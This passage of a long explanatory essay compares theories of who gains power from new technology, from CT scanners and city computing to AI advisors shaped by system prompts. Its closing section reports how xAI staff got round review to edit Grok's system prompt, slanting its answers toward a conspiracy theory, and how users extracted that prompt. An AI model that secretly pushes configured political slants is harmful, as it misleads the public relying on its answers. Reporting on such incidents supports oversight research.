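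For Suburban's technologists, the sum is 0.30 + 0.26 × 0.35, or about 0.39. For Urban's, it is 0.10 + 0.04 × 0.45, or about 0.12.

The layout of the published formula leaves it unclear whether the exponent also applies to the whole denominator, which would give (*r* / (1 + *r*))ᵃ. Suburban's technologists would then start with 51 percent of the decisions, but Barley found that the radiologists made most of them at first. The technologists would also get three quarters of the new procedures when the two groups were equally skilled, which makes little sense for a rule meant to reward skill. The reading in the table avoids both problems.

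The two groups learn by doing. Each learns faster the more its share of the decisions exceeds what it already knows:

learning rate = (share of decisions − knowledge) / time needed to accumulate knowledge

On the first day this gap is about 0.09 for Suburban's technologists and 0.02 for Urban's, so Suburban's technologists learn roughly five times as fast. A modest difference in starting skill therefore widens. At Urban, the radiologists make most of the decisions and learn from them, which gives them even more reason to make the next ones. The technologists barely improve because they rarely get to try anything.

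At Suburban, the radiologist at first learns slightly faster than the technologists, but hands over each procedure once they have mastered it and soon has little left to practise on. If knowledge cannot be lost (Black and colleagues leave out forgetting), the equations imply that the radiologist's knowledge levels off at around 55 percent. The technologists are making half the decisions by the time their knowledge reaches about 41 percent.

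In the model, control of the scanner passes to the technologists while the radiologists still know more about operating it, because the radiologists are assumed to defer when both groups know a procedure. Black and colleagues admit that this rule may seem generous, but defend it as consistent with how people behaved when the two groups were collaborating. That may well be true, but the rule means that relative expertise does not explain everything, even in the model named for it. A radiologist who enjoyed working the controls and had the rank to keep them could have held on to them for much longer.

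### Why threatened experts stop learning

Knowing less about the machine doesn't explain why Suburban's new radiologists left the room, because they could have stood beside the technologists and let them run the scanner, as the newcomers at Urban later did. Black and colleagues argue that the radiologists may have been comfortable handing over the controls but could not bear to have technologists correct their diagnoses, because their authority was based on diagnosis.

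To represent this, they gave each group a second stock, of diagnostic knowledge. The radiologists' knowledge can't fall below a minimum set by their medical training, while the technologists' knowledge has a ceiling, because working at a scanner doesn't replace medical school. The threat of a role reversal is the fraction of diagnostic knowledge that the technologists have and the radiologists lack. As the threat grows, the radiologists spend less time at the scanner, and their response is steep enough that a few embarrassing incidents drive most of them away.

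In the model, radiologists learn to read CT images only while they take part in the scanning. Those who leave to avoid embarrassment don't gain the skill that would make them less easily embarrassed. The technologists' small lead in reading the images persists, so the radiologists keep staying away. The same loop can also work in the radiologists' favour. If they can tolerate the first few weeks, they catch up and have less reason to leave.

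The radiologists' withdrawal also hurt the technologists' education. The technologists had learned about disease from radiologists who explained why one scan would be more useful than another, and those explanations stopped when the radiologists went back to their offices. Black and colleagues call the outcome occupational separation. The technologists gained plenty of discretion over how to make images, but they were losing the means to use it well because they had little idea of how those images informed a diagnosis.

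The loop may also explain why Urban's new radiologists stayed. The first radiologists there had dominated the scanner so thoroughly that after 105 days the technologists still knew very little about reading images. The new radiologists therefore had nothing to fear from them. Urban's early high-handedness made the later cooperation easier, though it also held back the technologists' learning.

### Equal novices and unequal experts

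Black and colleagues then ran the model with other combinations of staff. After nine simulated months, they scored each combination on "total practical knowledge", which is the technologists' operating knowledge and the radiologists' diagnostic knowledge combined, as a percentage of the maximum.

| | Novice technologists | Half-trained technologists | Expert technologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice radiologists | 99% | 55% | 75% |
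| Half-trained radiologists | 56% | 98% | 85% |
| Expert radiologists | 55% | 81% | 96% |

Here, a "novice" group starts with 10 percent of operating knowledge, a "half-trained" group with 50 percent and an "expert" group with 90 percent. Groups that start with more operating knowledge also start with more diagnostic knowledge.

Evenly matched groups do best at every level of expertise. When the radiologists start well ahead, they make the scans themselves and the technologists don't learn. When the technologists start ahead, the radiologists withdraw and stop learning to read the images. According to the table, a hospital with novice radiologists would do far worse hiring half-trained technologists than complete beginners.

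Choosing staff on this basis would be a mistake. The score measures what people know after nine months and leaves out the bad scans that two groups of beginners would make along the way. The model also assumes that radiologists learn to diagnose correctly through practice, which Black and colleagues themselves call simplistic. The 75 percent for novice radiologists with expert technologists is also less impressive than it looks. Expert technologists bring 40 more points of operating knowledge than half-trained ones, and operating knowledge is half the score. That alone could account for the 20-point difference, even if the radiologists learned no more with experts than with half-trained technologists.

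The more believable result is that the gap in expertise between the groups matters, not only how much each group knows. In *Collaborating across boundaries*, the dissertation where the model began, Black (2002) therefore recommends staffing and training that balance expertise between the groups.

The model isn't an independent test of Barley's account, because Black and colleagues built it from the same two hospitals and adjusted it until it resembled them. They acknowledge that they lost detail in translating somebody else's fieldwork into equations, and that the results depend on a clear hierarchy in which radiologists decide who makes the scan and who is present. The model also treats all members of a group as alike, so an experienced technologist can't teach a beginner. It shows that the explanation is coherent, and that a difference in starting skill is enough to send two similar departments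 in different directions. The evidence that this happens in real organizations is still mostly Barley's comparison of two hospitals.

### From scanners to AI advisors

In the hospital considering closing its rehabilitation ward, operating expertise means knowing which files to attach, how to word a question and which requests the system prompt will block. Interpretive expertise means knowing the subject in general, such as what happens to stroke patients who go home too early, and knowing where this particular advisor tends to go wrong.

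A director who once practised medicine knows a lot about medicine but perhaps nothing about how the advisor behaves. An analyst who has used the advisor every day for a year is in the opposite position. The situation was similar at Suburban, where technologists with a little knowledge of CT images corrected radiologists with years of medical training. If the analyst has to explain in a meeting that the director has misread the advisor's forecast, both may find it uncomfortable. The director may start asking for a written note instead, much as the radiologists retreated to their offices, and would then lose the chance to learn how the advisor fails.

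The comparison with CT scanners is less exact here because people had to make the diagnosis from the images a 1980s scanner produced, whereas a language model also interprets its own output. A director can ask the advisor what an occupancy rate means without admitting ignorance to a subordinate, which removes much of the embarrassment that drove the Suburban radiologists away.

Unfortunately, it also removes a warning. Radiologists new to CT could tell that they didn't understand the images, and they were right to be anxious. A clear paragraph about bed occupancy is easy to read even for someone who can't judge it. A director may therefore stay involved and feel competent without noticing that the forecast leaves out readmissions.

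The analyst's expertise is harder to assess too. In the model, the radiologists continually watch and question the technologists to compare their skills, and divide the work accordingly. An analyst who repeats the advisor's explanation can sound as if they understand rehabilitation medicine. If directors give discretion based on how knowledgeable people seem, a language model can affect who gets it, because it can make anyone seem more knowledgeable.

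Learning by doing may also work less well. A technologist can see fairly quickly whether a scan is usable. An analyst who asks about the ward might wait a year to find out whether the advice was good, and if the ward closes, nobody will see what would have happened had it stayed open. Practice with the advisor would then build operating expertise much faster than interpretive expertise. Ravindran goes further in *Is AI Creating Incompetent Experts?*, arguing that generative AI cuts short the learning that produces real expertise. That is an opinion piece, but the worry is reasonable where people accept the system's explanations instead of working out their own.

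### Junior consultants as teachers

A study of management consultants offers some evidence about whether hands-on users of a language model understand it better than their superiors. Katherine Kellogg, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and colleagues conducted it with the Boston Consulting Group (MIT Sloan, 2024). According to VentureBeat, the researchers interviewed 78 junior consultants in mid-2023 who had recently used GPT-4, then a leading language model, to solve a business problem in an experiment, but had no technical expertise in AI. The researchers asked how they would deal with managers' concerns about the risks of using GPT-4.

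The consultants' suggestions went against what experts in the technology recommended at the time. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the paper, the suggestions reflected a lack of deep understanding of what the system could do. They also focused on changing people's routines instead of the system's design, and on single projects instead of the organization that deploys the system. The hospital equivalent would be an analyst proposing that somebody double-check each answer about the ward, when the better remedy is for the head of informatics to connect the readmissions database.

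Gulati (2025), in a blog post about the paper, quotes its observation that status threat is often the main obstacle when juniors coach seniors in a new technology. The Suburban radiologists are a clear example. The consultants had the added problem of not knowing enough to coach well. An analyst may likewise have a large lead in operating the AI but hardly any in judging its answers. On the strict version of the second view, this analyst should gain little power over a director who knows the subject.

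In practice the analyst might still gain some power, because bad advice can be influential when the listener can't tell that it is bad. The interviews don't settle this, since they recorded what the consultants would recommend and did not measure whether any manager followed it. They are also more than three years old. People who have used language models daily since 2023 presumably understand them better than consultants who had just taken part in an experiment, and so do many of their managers.

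### When the advisor knows more than either of them

Black and colleagues model two groups of people with knowledge and a machine without any. A current AI advisor, however, may have more knowledge of rehabilitation medicine than the director and the analyst combined. The gap in general medical knowledge between the director and the analyst would then matter less, because both could get better explanations from the advisor than from each other.

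Knowledge of the hospital would matter more. The head nurse knows that builders closed half the ward last winter, and a director who walks around the building might know too, but an analyst who works only with the advisor and its files probably doesn't. The second view can account for this by counting local knowledge as part of interpretive expertise, but then the relevant expert may never have used the advisor.

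An operator's skills can also go out of date. Black and colleagues left this out because Barley's observations covered only nine months and a single machine. When the provider replaces the model, a way of phrasing questions that worked in the spring may stop working. What the analyst has learned is then worth less, but the director may not gain much. Someone who uses the advisor daily will notice the change first, and a director who took a training course in March may not notice it at all.

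Technologists never came to dominate radiologists the way Urban's radiologists dominated them. Black and colleagues attribute this to the radiologists' authority over diagnosis and their freedom to leave the scanner whenever working there became uncomfortable. The director may be similarly free to ignore the analyst's note, ask a different analyst or decide about the ward without the advisor. That freedom would matter much less if the board required an AI assessment for every closure, because skipping the analyst's meetings would not let the director avoid the analyst's work.

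## The view that those who already hold power keep it

On the third view, the hospital director's power to ignore or replace the analyst, or to cancel the AI advisor's contract, matters more than anything the analyst knows. Senior people decide which system to buy, who runs it and whether anyone has to follow its advice, usually in ways that suit them. If the AI's advice kept contradicting the director's plans, the director would probably cut it from the next budget.

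### Computers in American city halls

The classic evidence comes from a project at the University of California, Irvine, that studied computing in American local governments from 1973 to 1978. James Danziger, William Dutton, Rob Kling and Kenneth Kraemer wrote the project's book, *Computers and politics* (1982). Kraemer and Dutton had already published findings on who gained influence in *The Interests Served by Technological Reform* (1979), which tested five predictions that were common at the time.

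Kraemer and Dutton used the term "reinforcement politics" for the prediction that whoever already ran a city would shape its computing and become more powerful as a result. Others expected computers to strengthen professional administrators, who could use them to monitor their staff. Some thought technicians would gain, because only they understood the machines, or elected politicians, because they had formal control of the organization. A more optimistic prediction was that everyone would gain something.

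In 1976 the researchers collected data in 42 cities with more than 50,000 people. All the cities used computers, some much more than others. Officials filled in questionnaires, and investigators spent an average of three person-weeks on each city. The investigators then judged whether computing had raised, lowered or had no effect on the influence of each kind of official.

They judged that computing had affected somebody's influence in about 80 percent of the cities, but no group gained everywhere. City managers, the professionals whom many American councils appoint to run the administration, gained influence in about 27 percent of the cities, as did planners. Mayors gained in 19 percent and department heads in 18 percent. Councils gained in only 5 percent and lost in 20 percent. When one kind of official gained, the others in the same city were no more likely to gain, which counts against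 the idea that everyone benefits together.

The form of government better predicted who gained influence. Mayors tended to gain it in cities that gave them a strong role, and managers in cities they ran. In larger cities, where departments were more independent, influence tended to move toward the departments and the planners. Kraemer and Dutton concluded that computing usually strengthened the existing distribution of power.

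Kraemer and King (2003) argue in *Information Technology and Administrative Reform* that those in power keep it because top managers and their direct subordinates make the decisions about computing, and use it to get information, control resources and justify their choices to others. The research they review on middle managers fits this explanation well. Middle managers who controlled decisions about computing tended to use it to increase their own numbers, while top managers who controlled those decisions tended to use it to cut middle managers, especially when money was short.

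The third view has more difficulty explaining the planners' gains, which were as frequent as the managers'. Planners maintained and analysed the cities' data, so they are the study's closest match to the hospital's analyst. Kraemer and Dutton attribute the gains to the standing that planners already had, because federal grants had made planning more important and planners in large cities had some autonomy. That may be right, but a supporter of the first view could answer that the planners gained because other officials needed their data. The investigators visited each city during one period and reconstructed the changes from interviews, so their ratings can't show which explanation is correct.

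Computers also mattered much less in 1976. Each type of official made general use of the cities' data banks, which held facts about residents and the local economy, in only about 10 percent of the cities. Leaders can easily keep control of a tool that hardly anyone uses. If a hospital board requires an AI advisor to assess every closure, the advisor plays a much larger part in the decision than those data banks did.

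*The Political Character of Computerization in Service Organizations* (Kraemer and Kling, 1985) reported a larger survey of what local governments had chosen to computerize. Kraemer and Kling sent questionnaires to the computing managers of more than 700 cities and counties, and about 80 percent replied. They compared the answers with a list of 264 applications that at least one American local government had used. Applications for internal administration made up 68 percent of those installed, compared with 61 percent of the list. Kraemer and Kling took this as a sign that computing followed the priorities of established interests.

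Their numbers only modestly support that reading. Routine administration, such as payroll, made up 51 percent of the systems governments had installed, compared with 40 percent of the list. Systems for controlling employees were slightly rarer in cities than on the list, and leaders who wanted more control over their staff would presumably have bought more of them. City halls seem instead to have computerized the paperwork they already had. That would also have left existing arrangements in place, but without anyone needing to defend their power.

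Kraemer and King acknowledge that much of their evidence dates from the 1960s to the 1980s, and that some businesses have changed dramatically with the help of computing. They note that Dell, one of their main examples, was a relative newcomer that took customers from established computer makers. A hospital director may therefore have less to fear from the analyst than from a rival hospital that organizes its work differently.

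### An accounting system designed at head office

The information-systems researcher M. Lynne Markus studied a case in which a system did shift power. Her 1983 article, *Power, politics, and MIS implementation*, compares explanations of why people resist management information systems (MIS). She traced resistance to how a system's design interacts with the organization around it, not simply to stubborn users or bad software. An earlier working paper, *Power, Politics and MIS Implementation* (Markus, 1980), describes the case in detail.

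At the Golden Triangle Corporation, a maker of chemical and energy products with sales of more than $3 billion, divisional accountants used to store their transactions however they liked and send summaries to the corporate accountants. The divisional accountants could therefore explain an unusual item before anyone above them saw it. The company then introduced the Financial Information System (FIS), which put every transaction into one database under the corporate accountants' control. FIS produced the summaries automatically, and the corporate accountants could examine any division's records whenever they wanted.

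The corporate accounting office was new and had little authority. It could give the divisions "broad policy guidelines", but the divisional accountants reported to their own general managers. Its head was a rival of the chemical divisions' controller, who supplied all the office's data. Several employees told Markus that the head had started FIS largely to get around the controller.

In 1972 the company bought an accounting package that kept each division's data separate, as before. A team from corporate accounting and data processing then spent more than two and a half years modifying it and replaced the separate databases with a single one. The team asked the divisional accountants for help only in 1974, when it needed them to start setting up the database.

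Joining FIS was officially voluntary, but a division that waited had to supply the same information by hand. All the major divisions had joined by the end of 1975. One of them also kept its old ledgers for two years, until somebody carried them away, and blamed FIS whenever the figures didn't match.

The divisional accountants complained, correctly, that FIS was slow, unreliable and hard to use. By March 1978 the technical staff had fixed most of these problems, but about a year later Markus found that the accountants were still resisting. She concluded that their technical complaints had partly hidden a more serious one, that they were losing control of how the company measured their divisions' profits.

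This case only partly supports the third view. The corporate accountants had access to head office's money but little power over the divisions until they designed a system that gave them some. The divisional accountants, who had been stronger, lost control of the basic transaction data. They accepted FIS for balance sheets and taxes but kept some control by continuing to calculate product profits in their own system.

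Markus argues that access to information is probably a weaker source of power than control over who gets access and which information the organization keeps. Suppose the hospital's finance director connects the AI advisor directly to every ward's records. The ward managers can still see all their own data, but they lose the chance to explain a bad month before the finance director asks about it. Markus would expect them to resist more if the finance director is their equal than if the order comes from someone above them all.

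### Judges and radiologists who set the tool aside

People below the top of an organization can also protect the power they already have. In *Algorithms in practice* (2017), the sociologist Angèle Christin compared how legal professionals and web journalists used algorithms. In both settings, she found that the algorithms' actual effects differed from their intended ones. Both groups limited the algorithms' influence on their daily work by dragging their feet, gaming the algorithms or criticizing them openly.

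According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, prosecutors and judges in Christin's research had practical reasons to resist a risk assessment tool. They felt threatened because it could help others monitor their performance and limit their discretion. Sociologist Sarah Brayne found similar worries among Los Angeles police officers who used a crime prediction system.

Since 2020, judges in Pennsylvania have had a tool for assessing an offender's risk at sentencing. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of how they use it, finds that they overwhelmingly ignore its recommendations and argues that individual judges' distrust of the tool cannot account for this. If so, better accuracy or training may not change what decision-makers do with an AI advisor.

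Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina found more variation in their 2022 study of three radiology departments at a large American hospital. The departments used AI tools to help diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and estimate bone age. The tools' results often differed from the radiologists' first judgments and came without explanation, which made the radiologists less certain. Only the radiologists who diagnosed lung cancer consistently took the results into account. They had worked out ways to question the AI's findings and relate them to their own, although this took effort. The radiologists in the other two departments had not, and they did not use the AI's results in their final judgments.

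In all these places the formal decision-makers kept the decision, as the third view predicts. But the people who introduced the Pennsylvania tool presumably had some power too, and they wanted judges to use it. So "those who already hold power" can refer to two groups who disagree. A hospital director who buys an advisor, for example, may win the argument with the analyst and then find that the senior doctors never read its advice.

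Professionals can also keep their power in a way that makes it harder to oversee. In a *Social Problems* article comparing police and courts, Brayne and Christin concluded that predictive technologies move discretion to less visible and less accountable parts of an organization. If the hospital's doctors attach the advisor's assessment to every file but then decide the case in the corridor, the board will see a complete set of assessments and know less than before about who decided.

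### Two projects at a fashion company

*Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, a more recent study by Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran, followed a team of AI developers at a multinational fashion company, called Weave in the paper, from October 2019 to December 2023. The team reported directly to the chief operating officer and grew from ten people to more than fifty. It had money and support from senior management, but it could not order anyone in another department to explain their work.

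In the first project, the developers had to improve how Weave distributed about 5,000 products a week among roughly 180 stores. Ten employees called allocators decided which stores got which products. The head of supply chain introduced the developers to the allocators' manager, who emailed all ten to tell them to offer times for interviews. The allocators explained that they often overrode the company's sales forecasts because they knew the stores better. The developers replaced the simple forecasting formula with a neural network, a model that learns patterns from past data, and left the allocators' screens unchanged. By early 2022 every allocator had the new tool.

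The second project aimed to improve how stores scheduled their staff, and it involved many of the same methods and the same developers. About 180 store managers, working under 36 district managers, made the schedules. The developers had to go through regional and district managers to reach each store manager. They chose nine and were able to meet five. At one store in Los Angeles, they waited almost half an hour and then saw only an assistant manager.

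Narayanan and colleagues attribute the different results to three conditions.

| Condition | Distributing products | Scheduling staff |
|---|---|---|
| Clear control of the task | The allocators decided alone, under one manager | Finance, district managers and store managers all wanted a say |
| Importance to the expert's job | Allocation was the allocators' main work | Scheduling was a side task for store managers |
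| Similar ways of working | All ten allocators worked in much the same way | Practice varied with store size, customers and the manager's experience |

The people involved in scheduling disagreed about what made a good schedule. The finance team wanted to keep payroll low compared with sales, district managers wanted to match staff to the number of visitors, and store managers wanted to give their best full-time workers a steady 40 hours. The developers eventually built the tool the finance team wanted, mostly because that team was the most involved and pleasing it seemed the easiest way to finish. Most of the developers expected the tool to fail. In a trial at 20 stores, it made no measurable difference because the store managers largely ignored it. Weave's executives cancelled it in November 2023 and began looking for a tool from an outside company.

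The study covers only two projects at one company. The first had all three conditions and the second had none, so the study can't show how much each condition mattered. It does show how much the developers relied on other people's authority. The allocators cooperated partly because they cared about the tool and partly because their manager told them to. The finance team had enough authority to get its tool built, but not enough to get store managers to use it.

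By the end of 2023 Weave employed about half as many allocators as before, apparently because the new forecasts needed much less human correction. Narayanan and colleagues mention this only in a footnote. One allocator had told the developers that with perfect forecasts, "you wouldn't need us anymore". On the first view the allocators should have been in a strong position, because there were only ten of them, nobody else made their decisions, and they knew things about the stores that the forecasts missed.

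The store managers gave the developers very little help and kept control of their schedules. The allocators helped and lost perhaps half their jobs, although Weave may have had other reasons for the cuts. This is probably the study's best evidence for the third view. The allocators' knowledge made them hard to replace, but it protected them only until their superiors had a tool that could do much of their work.

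### When a leader can dismiss but cannot judge

The main objection to the third view is that the power to dismiss somebody does not include the ability to judge their work. A director who suspects that the analyst's notes are bad can appoint a new analyst, but has to choose the replacement and read the new notes with no more knowledge than before. The threat of dismissal also discourages only the mistakes the director is likely to notice. The Dutch police managers outranked the intelligence officers, but their rank did not help them discover that the officers had stopped relying on the algorithm.

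Markus describes a second company, JHM, where a manager had plenty of power over a plant but still received bad information from it. JHM put two plants into a new division in 1973, and the division manager wanted a shared computer system to track production and forecast profits. One plant enthusiastically adopted the production-control part in 1976, but the other, Athens, did not. In early 1977 the division manager told Athens to start using it within six months or have its systems staff report to the division's accounting manager.

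Athens started entering data because of the manager's threat. Later that year division headquarters began to base decisions on the new reports, and it eventually noticed errors and traced them to Athens. Each time headquarters complained, Athens cleaned up the data, but the errors returned. Headquarters finally sent someone to investigate, who found that Athens was still running its own older system and made corrections only there, while feeding the new one just to keep headquarters happy.

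In 1979 headquarters sent a troubleshooter to make Athens use the system's production plan as well, and by the middle of the year Athens was using it. Headquarters took the credit, and one of the plant's production controllers complained, "Now they think we're using it just to make them feel good." Markus thinks Athens used the plan because business had picked up and the controllers could no longer keep track of everything in their heads. Those who handled more products used the system more. If Markus is right, headquarters misunderstood why the plant cooperated as well as why it had resisted.

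The finance team at Weave had a similar problem with an older spreadsheet, which set a limit on the hours each store could schedule. One store manager admitted to entering a random number and adjusting it until the spreadsheet showed the required payroll percentage. Another had scheduled 2,116 hours in a week when the limit was 1,814. The finance team saw that stores with similar sales had very different payroll costs and assumed that some managers lacked skill. But according to Narayanan and colleagues, many managers had agreed with their district managers to bypass the spreadsheet when necessary.

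Leaders can intervene in these situations. When the JHM division manager reviewed the new system in 1976, the design team, dominated by staff from the enthusiastic plant, was building it for the plants' needs. The manager had asked for a report that would help run the whole division and needed no technical knowledge to see that the plans didn't include one. The manager then put a trusted subordinate in charge.

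A hospital director can use authority in the same way when a note is late or a page of figures is missing. Authority is much harder to use when the note arrives on time and looks complete but leaves out patients who return after an early discharge. The director can still replace the analyst but has no reason to.

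## The view that power goes to those who design and configure the system

If the hospital director replaced the analyst, the new analyst would use the same AI advisor, with the same missing database and the same instruction against recommending new staff. On the fourth view, this makes the head of informatics more powerful than any analyst, and OpenAI perhaps more powerful than either. Whoever designs or configures the advisor shapes every note, including those by future analysts, whereas an analyst shapes only one note at a time.

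### From grant officers to programmers

Scholars of public administration developed this view long before language models. In 1980 the American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that welfare workers, police officers and other "street-level bureaucrats" make policy as well as carry it out, because written rules never settle every case. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Bovens and Zouridis used evidence from two Dutch agencies to argue that computers had since moved much of this discretion to the people who design the systems.

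Officials at an agency that awarded student grants used to have a lot of freedom to decide whether each applicant was gifted enough and poor enough. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They might give a woman less than a man because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education.

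The agency began to mechanize in the mid-1960s. At first the computers only stored information and printed the officials' decisions. But automating one step meant standardizing the steps before it. Printed decisions needed a template with fixed categories, and those categories determined which facts the agency had to collect. By the early 1980s the officials were still formally responsible for each grant, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the students' forms and the computer decided. A person assessed the application only if the student objected.

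Traffic fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990 a police officer who stopped a speeding driver could give a warning instead of a fine, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge could hear the remaining cases. A new law then moved ordinary traffic offences out of criminal law. Cameras photographed the licence plates, and computers at a central collection agency sent out the fines without anyone looking at the case. Prosecutors could no longer reduce a fine if the driver showed that a traffic sign had been missing.

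Bovens and Zouridis concluded that system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts had become the new equivalents of street-level bureaucrats. These specialists had to define the law's vague terms, choose which databases to connect and turn legal rules into decision trees. In the student finance system, they translated the rules on travel expenses in a way that the administrative court later rejected.

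That example is brief, but it is probably the article's best evidence. If a court could read the same law differently, the designers had chosen an interpretation rather than just copied the law into software. An official who misread the rule would have got some students' allowances wrong, but the software could repeat the mistake for every student it covered. The designers' power was still limited, because a student could take the agency to court and win.

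The argument covered only large "decision-making factories" that apply detailed rules to thousands of similar cases. Bovens and Zouridis left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. No law sets out if-then rules for when a hospital should close a rehabilitation ward, so under the original argument the director's discretion would have been fairly safe.

### Whether the designers got the discretion

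Almost two decades later, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) reported in *Automated Discretion* that the change had gone further. Computers made 77 percent of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and decided about 90 percent of the 11 million tax returns that people submitted each year. The systems also selected which cases officials would see. The tax authority's figure for a person's income went into a national database, and other agencies used it to decide on means-tested benefits.

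At the agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of software developers worked in a separate building nearby and were free to think up new applications. They had no formal authority, and managers chose which of their proposals to adopt. Zouridis and colleagues nevertheless judged that the developers steered much of the software's development, because the managers were mostly choosing among the developers' ideas.

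This closely resembles Aghion and Tirole's distinction. Ministers and top managers kept the right to decide, and the people who prepared the options gained influence. But the chapter doesn't report how often managers rejected a proposal or whether they understood what they were approving. Zouridis and colleagues call for more research on how engineers and managers deal with one another.

They also found that the decision rules in the child benefit and tax systems were virtually untraceable, and that even IT experts could not separate them from the rest of the process. The agencies had been adding to old software for years. Today's engineers can hardly exercise power through rules they can't find. Some of the discretion that front-line staff lost may therefore now belong to nobody, with decisions still following choices made by programmers who have since retired.

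Others doubt that discretion left the front line at all. According to Zouridis and colleagues, a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar found that officials in such agencies still had room to interpret and choose, but that automation concealed it. Reports and work instructions had replaced conversations between officials and the managers, lawyers and policymakers who used to supervise them. This problem differs from the one Bovens and Zouridis described and is in some ways worse for oversight, because managers may stop looking for discretion they believe the computer has removed.

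De Boer and Raaphorst (2021), in *Automation and discretion*, tested part of the argument by surveying 549 inspectors at the Dutch food and product safety authority. Inspectors who worked with automated decision support felt that they had less discretion. They also reported applying rules more strictly, as expected, and, unexpectedly, taking more account of the opinions of others, such as fellow inspectors. But the loss of perceived discretion did not explain either change. The survey also can't show whether programmers gained the discretion that inspectors felt they had lost.

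Later writers have mostly qualified this view. Buffat (2015), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government*, contrasts the "curtailment thesis", that technology reduces front-line discretion, with an "enablement thesis" that stresses what technology offers front-line workers. In a case study of one agency's digitization, Alshallaqi found that designers' and front-line workers' discretion shaped each other, without either displacing the other. However, *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) holds that automation tends to concentrate discretion in a fairly small number of system designers and data analysts.

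The Dutch crime prediction system is a useful test of the claim by Zouridis and colleagues that algorithms now decide where police officers go. The data scientists who built it refused to change it, and the intelligence officers stopped relying on its predictions. Designing the system gave the data scientists a great deal of control over the map but little over where officers patrolled.

At the student grants agency, a computer printed the decision and sent it to the student without anyone intervening. The fourth view is much stronger where the system decides, as it did there, than where it only advises. In the hospital, by contrast, the director and the analyst can both depart from the advisor's answer, and the informatics head's power depends on how often they do.

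### Changing the advice by editing a paragraph

It took about twenty years and a new act of parliament to turn the student grants agency into a system that made decisions by itself, but the hospital's informatics head can change its AI advisor in a morning. If the head adds a sentence to the system prompt asking the advisor to favour proposals that reduce fixed costs, anyone who then asks about the ward, the pharmacy or the canteen may get an answer that leans toward cuts. The change involves no new form, training day or notice to staff.

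Language models also let the people who configure them influence decisions that have no fixed rules. Dutch designers could automate student grants because the law reduced them to categories. A model can assess whether to close a hospital ward without such rules, and a configurer can influence the assessment without being able to say exactly what it should depend on.

In their review of research on system prompts, Neumann and colleagues quote papers that describe changing a model through its prompt as "almost seamless". They also quote the complaint that people who write prompts are "essentially operating blind", because they can read the text but can't easily predict what it will do. Much of the work is trial and error. Neumann and colleagues warn that governing models through their prompts can give a "false sense of control".

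Their warning concerns regulators, but it also applies to the informatics head. A programmer who sets a threshold at 60 knows which cases will pass, but an informatics head who asks a language model to prefer lower fixed costs may get a slight change of emphasis, no change at all, or a recommendation to close the intensive care unit. Language models let those who configure them exercise power faster and more broadly, but less exactly. Experiments on prompt wording can measure how large the effects typically are.

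A configurer's control may also not last, because the settings are easy to edit. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) argues that governments build checks into AI systems so that overseers can follow what the administration does, and that after an election the same checks can make the administration easier for new leaders to steer. A hospital could have a similar problem if its board approves of how the current informatics head configures the advisor but forgets that a successor will inherit every setting.

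### The edits to Grok

The best-documented case of someone changing a widely used model's standing instructions without permission comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok answers questions on the social network X. The company now operates as SpaceXSI, according to its *Terms of Service* (2026).

In February 2025, Grok briefly declined to use sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had changed the system prompt without asking anyone for confirmation, thinking it would help (Fortune, 2025). According to eWeek, he also said that code reviewers had missed the change, that xAI reversed it as soon as it learned of it, and that Musk was never involved. Users had found the instruction by getting Grok to show its system prompt, which xAI did not try to keep secret.

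It happened again three months later, when somebody changed the prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said an unauthorized modification had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The topic was "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), Grok brought it up when users asked about a photograph of a dog and about a baseball player's statistics. When users objected, Grok apologized and then returned to the subject.

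Users noticed the replies, and Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, documented them the same day. On May 15 Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that this may have been a side effect of the altered prompt, which reportedly included an instruction to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives" in general. If so, whoever edited the prompt changed Grok's answers on a subject they may not have had in mind.

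xAI said that somebody had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) also reported. It did not name the person. It restored the earlier prompt, promised extra checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, set up a monitoring team to work around the clock, and began publishing its system prompts.

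The incident showed that at least one person could change what Grok told the public, in the middle of the night and without a second person's approval. xAI already had a review process and had learned about its weakness in February. A hospital with one informatics head and no review process would probably do worse.

People discovered the tampering only because the result was absurd. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, those answers would have been slanted, but readers who already held that view might have found them sensible. The informatics head's preference for lower fixed costs would be equally hard to spot, since it would appear only in answers about money. Clumsy tampering is much easier to find, so the known cases are probably a poor guide to how often tampering happens.

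### Whose preferences lasted

Changes that xAI authorized also drew attention. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had instructed Grok to assume that some media information was biased, and that users were complaining that Grok had shifted to the right. WUSF (2025) describes a case in which Musk intervened more personally. After Grok told a user that the greatest threat to Western civilization was misinformation and disinformation, Musk was displeased and promised to fix the answer by morning. The new answer was low fertility rates, a long-standing concern of Musk's.

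The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how the newspaper tried to measure the effect of xAI's system prompts. Its reporters put 41 political questions from the research organization NORC to Grok through xAI's programming interface, each time with a system prompt that xAI had previously used. According to FlowingData's (2025) summary, xAI's updates had moved more than half the answers to the right by July 11, especially on government and the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion.

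If xAI was trying to make Grok more conservative, its answers still moved left on a third of the questions, even though xAI had full control of the prompt and a strong reason to get it right. An informatics head who tries to make the advisor more cautious about closures might likewise make it more cautious about closing wards but less cautious about closing clinics.

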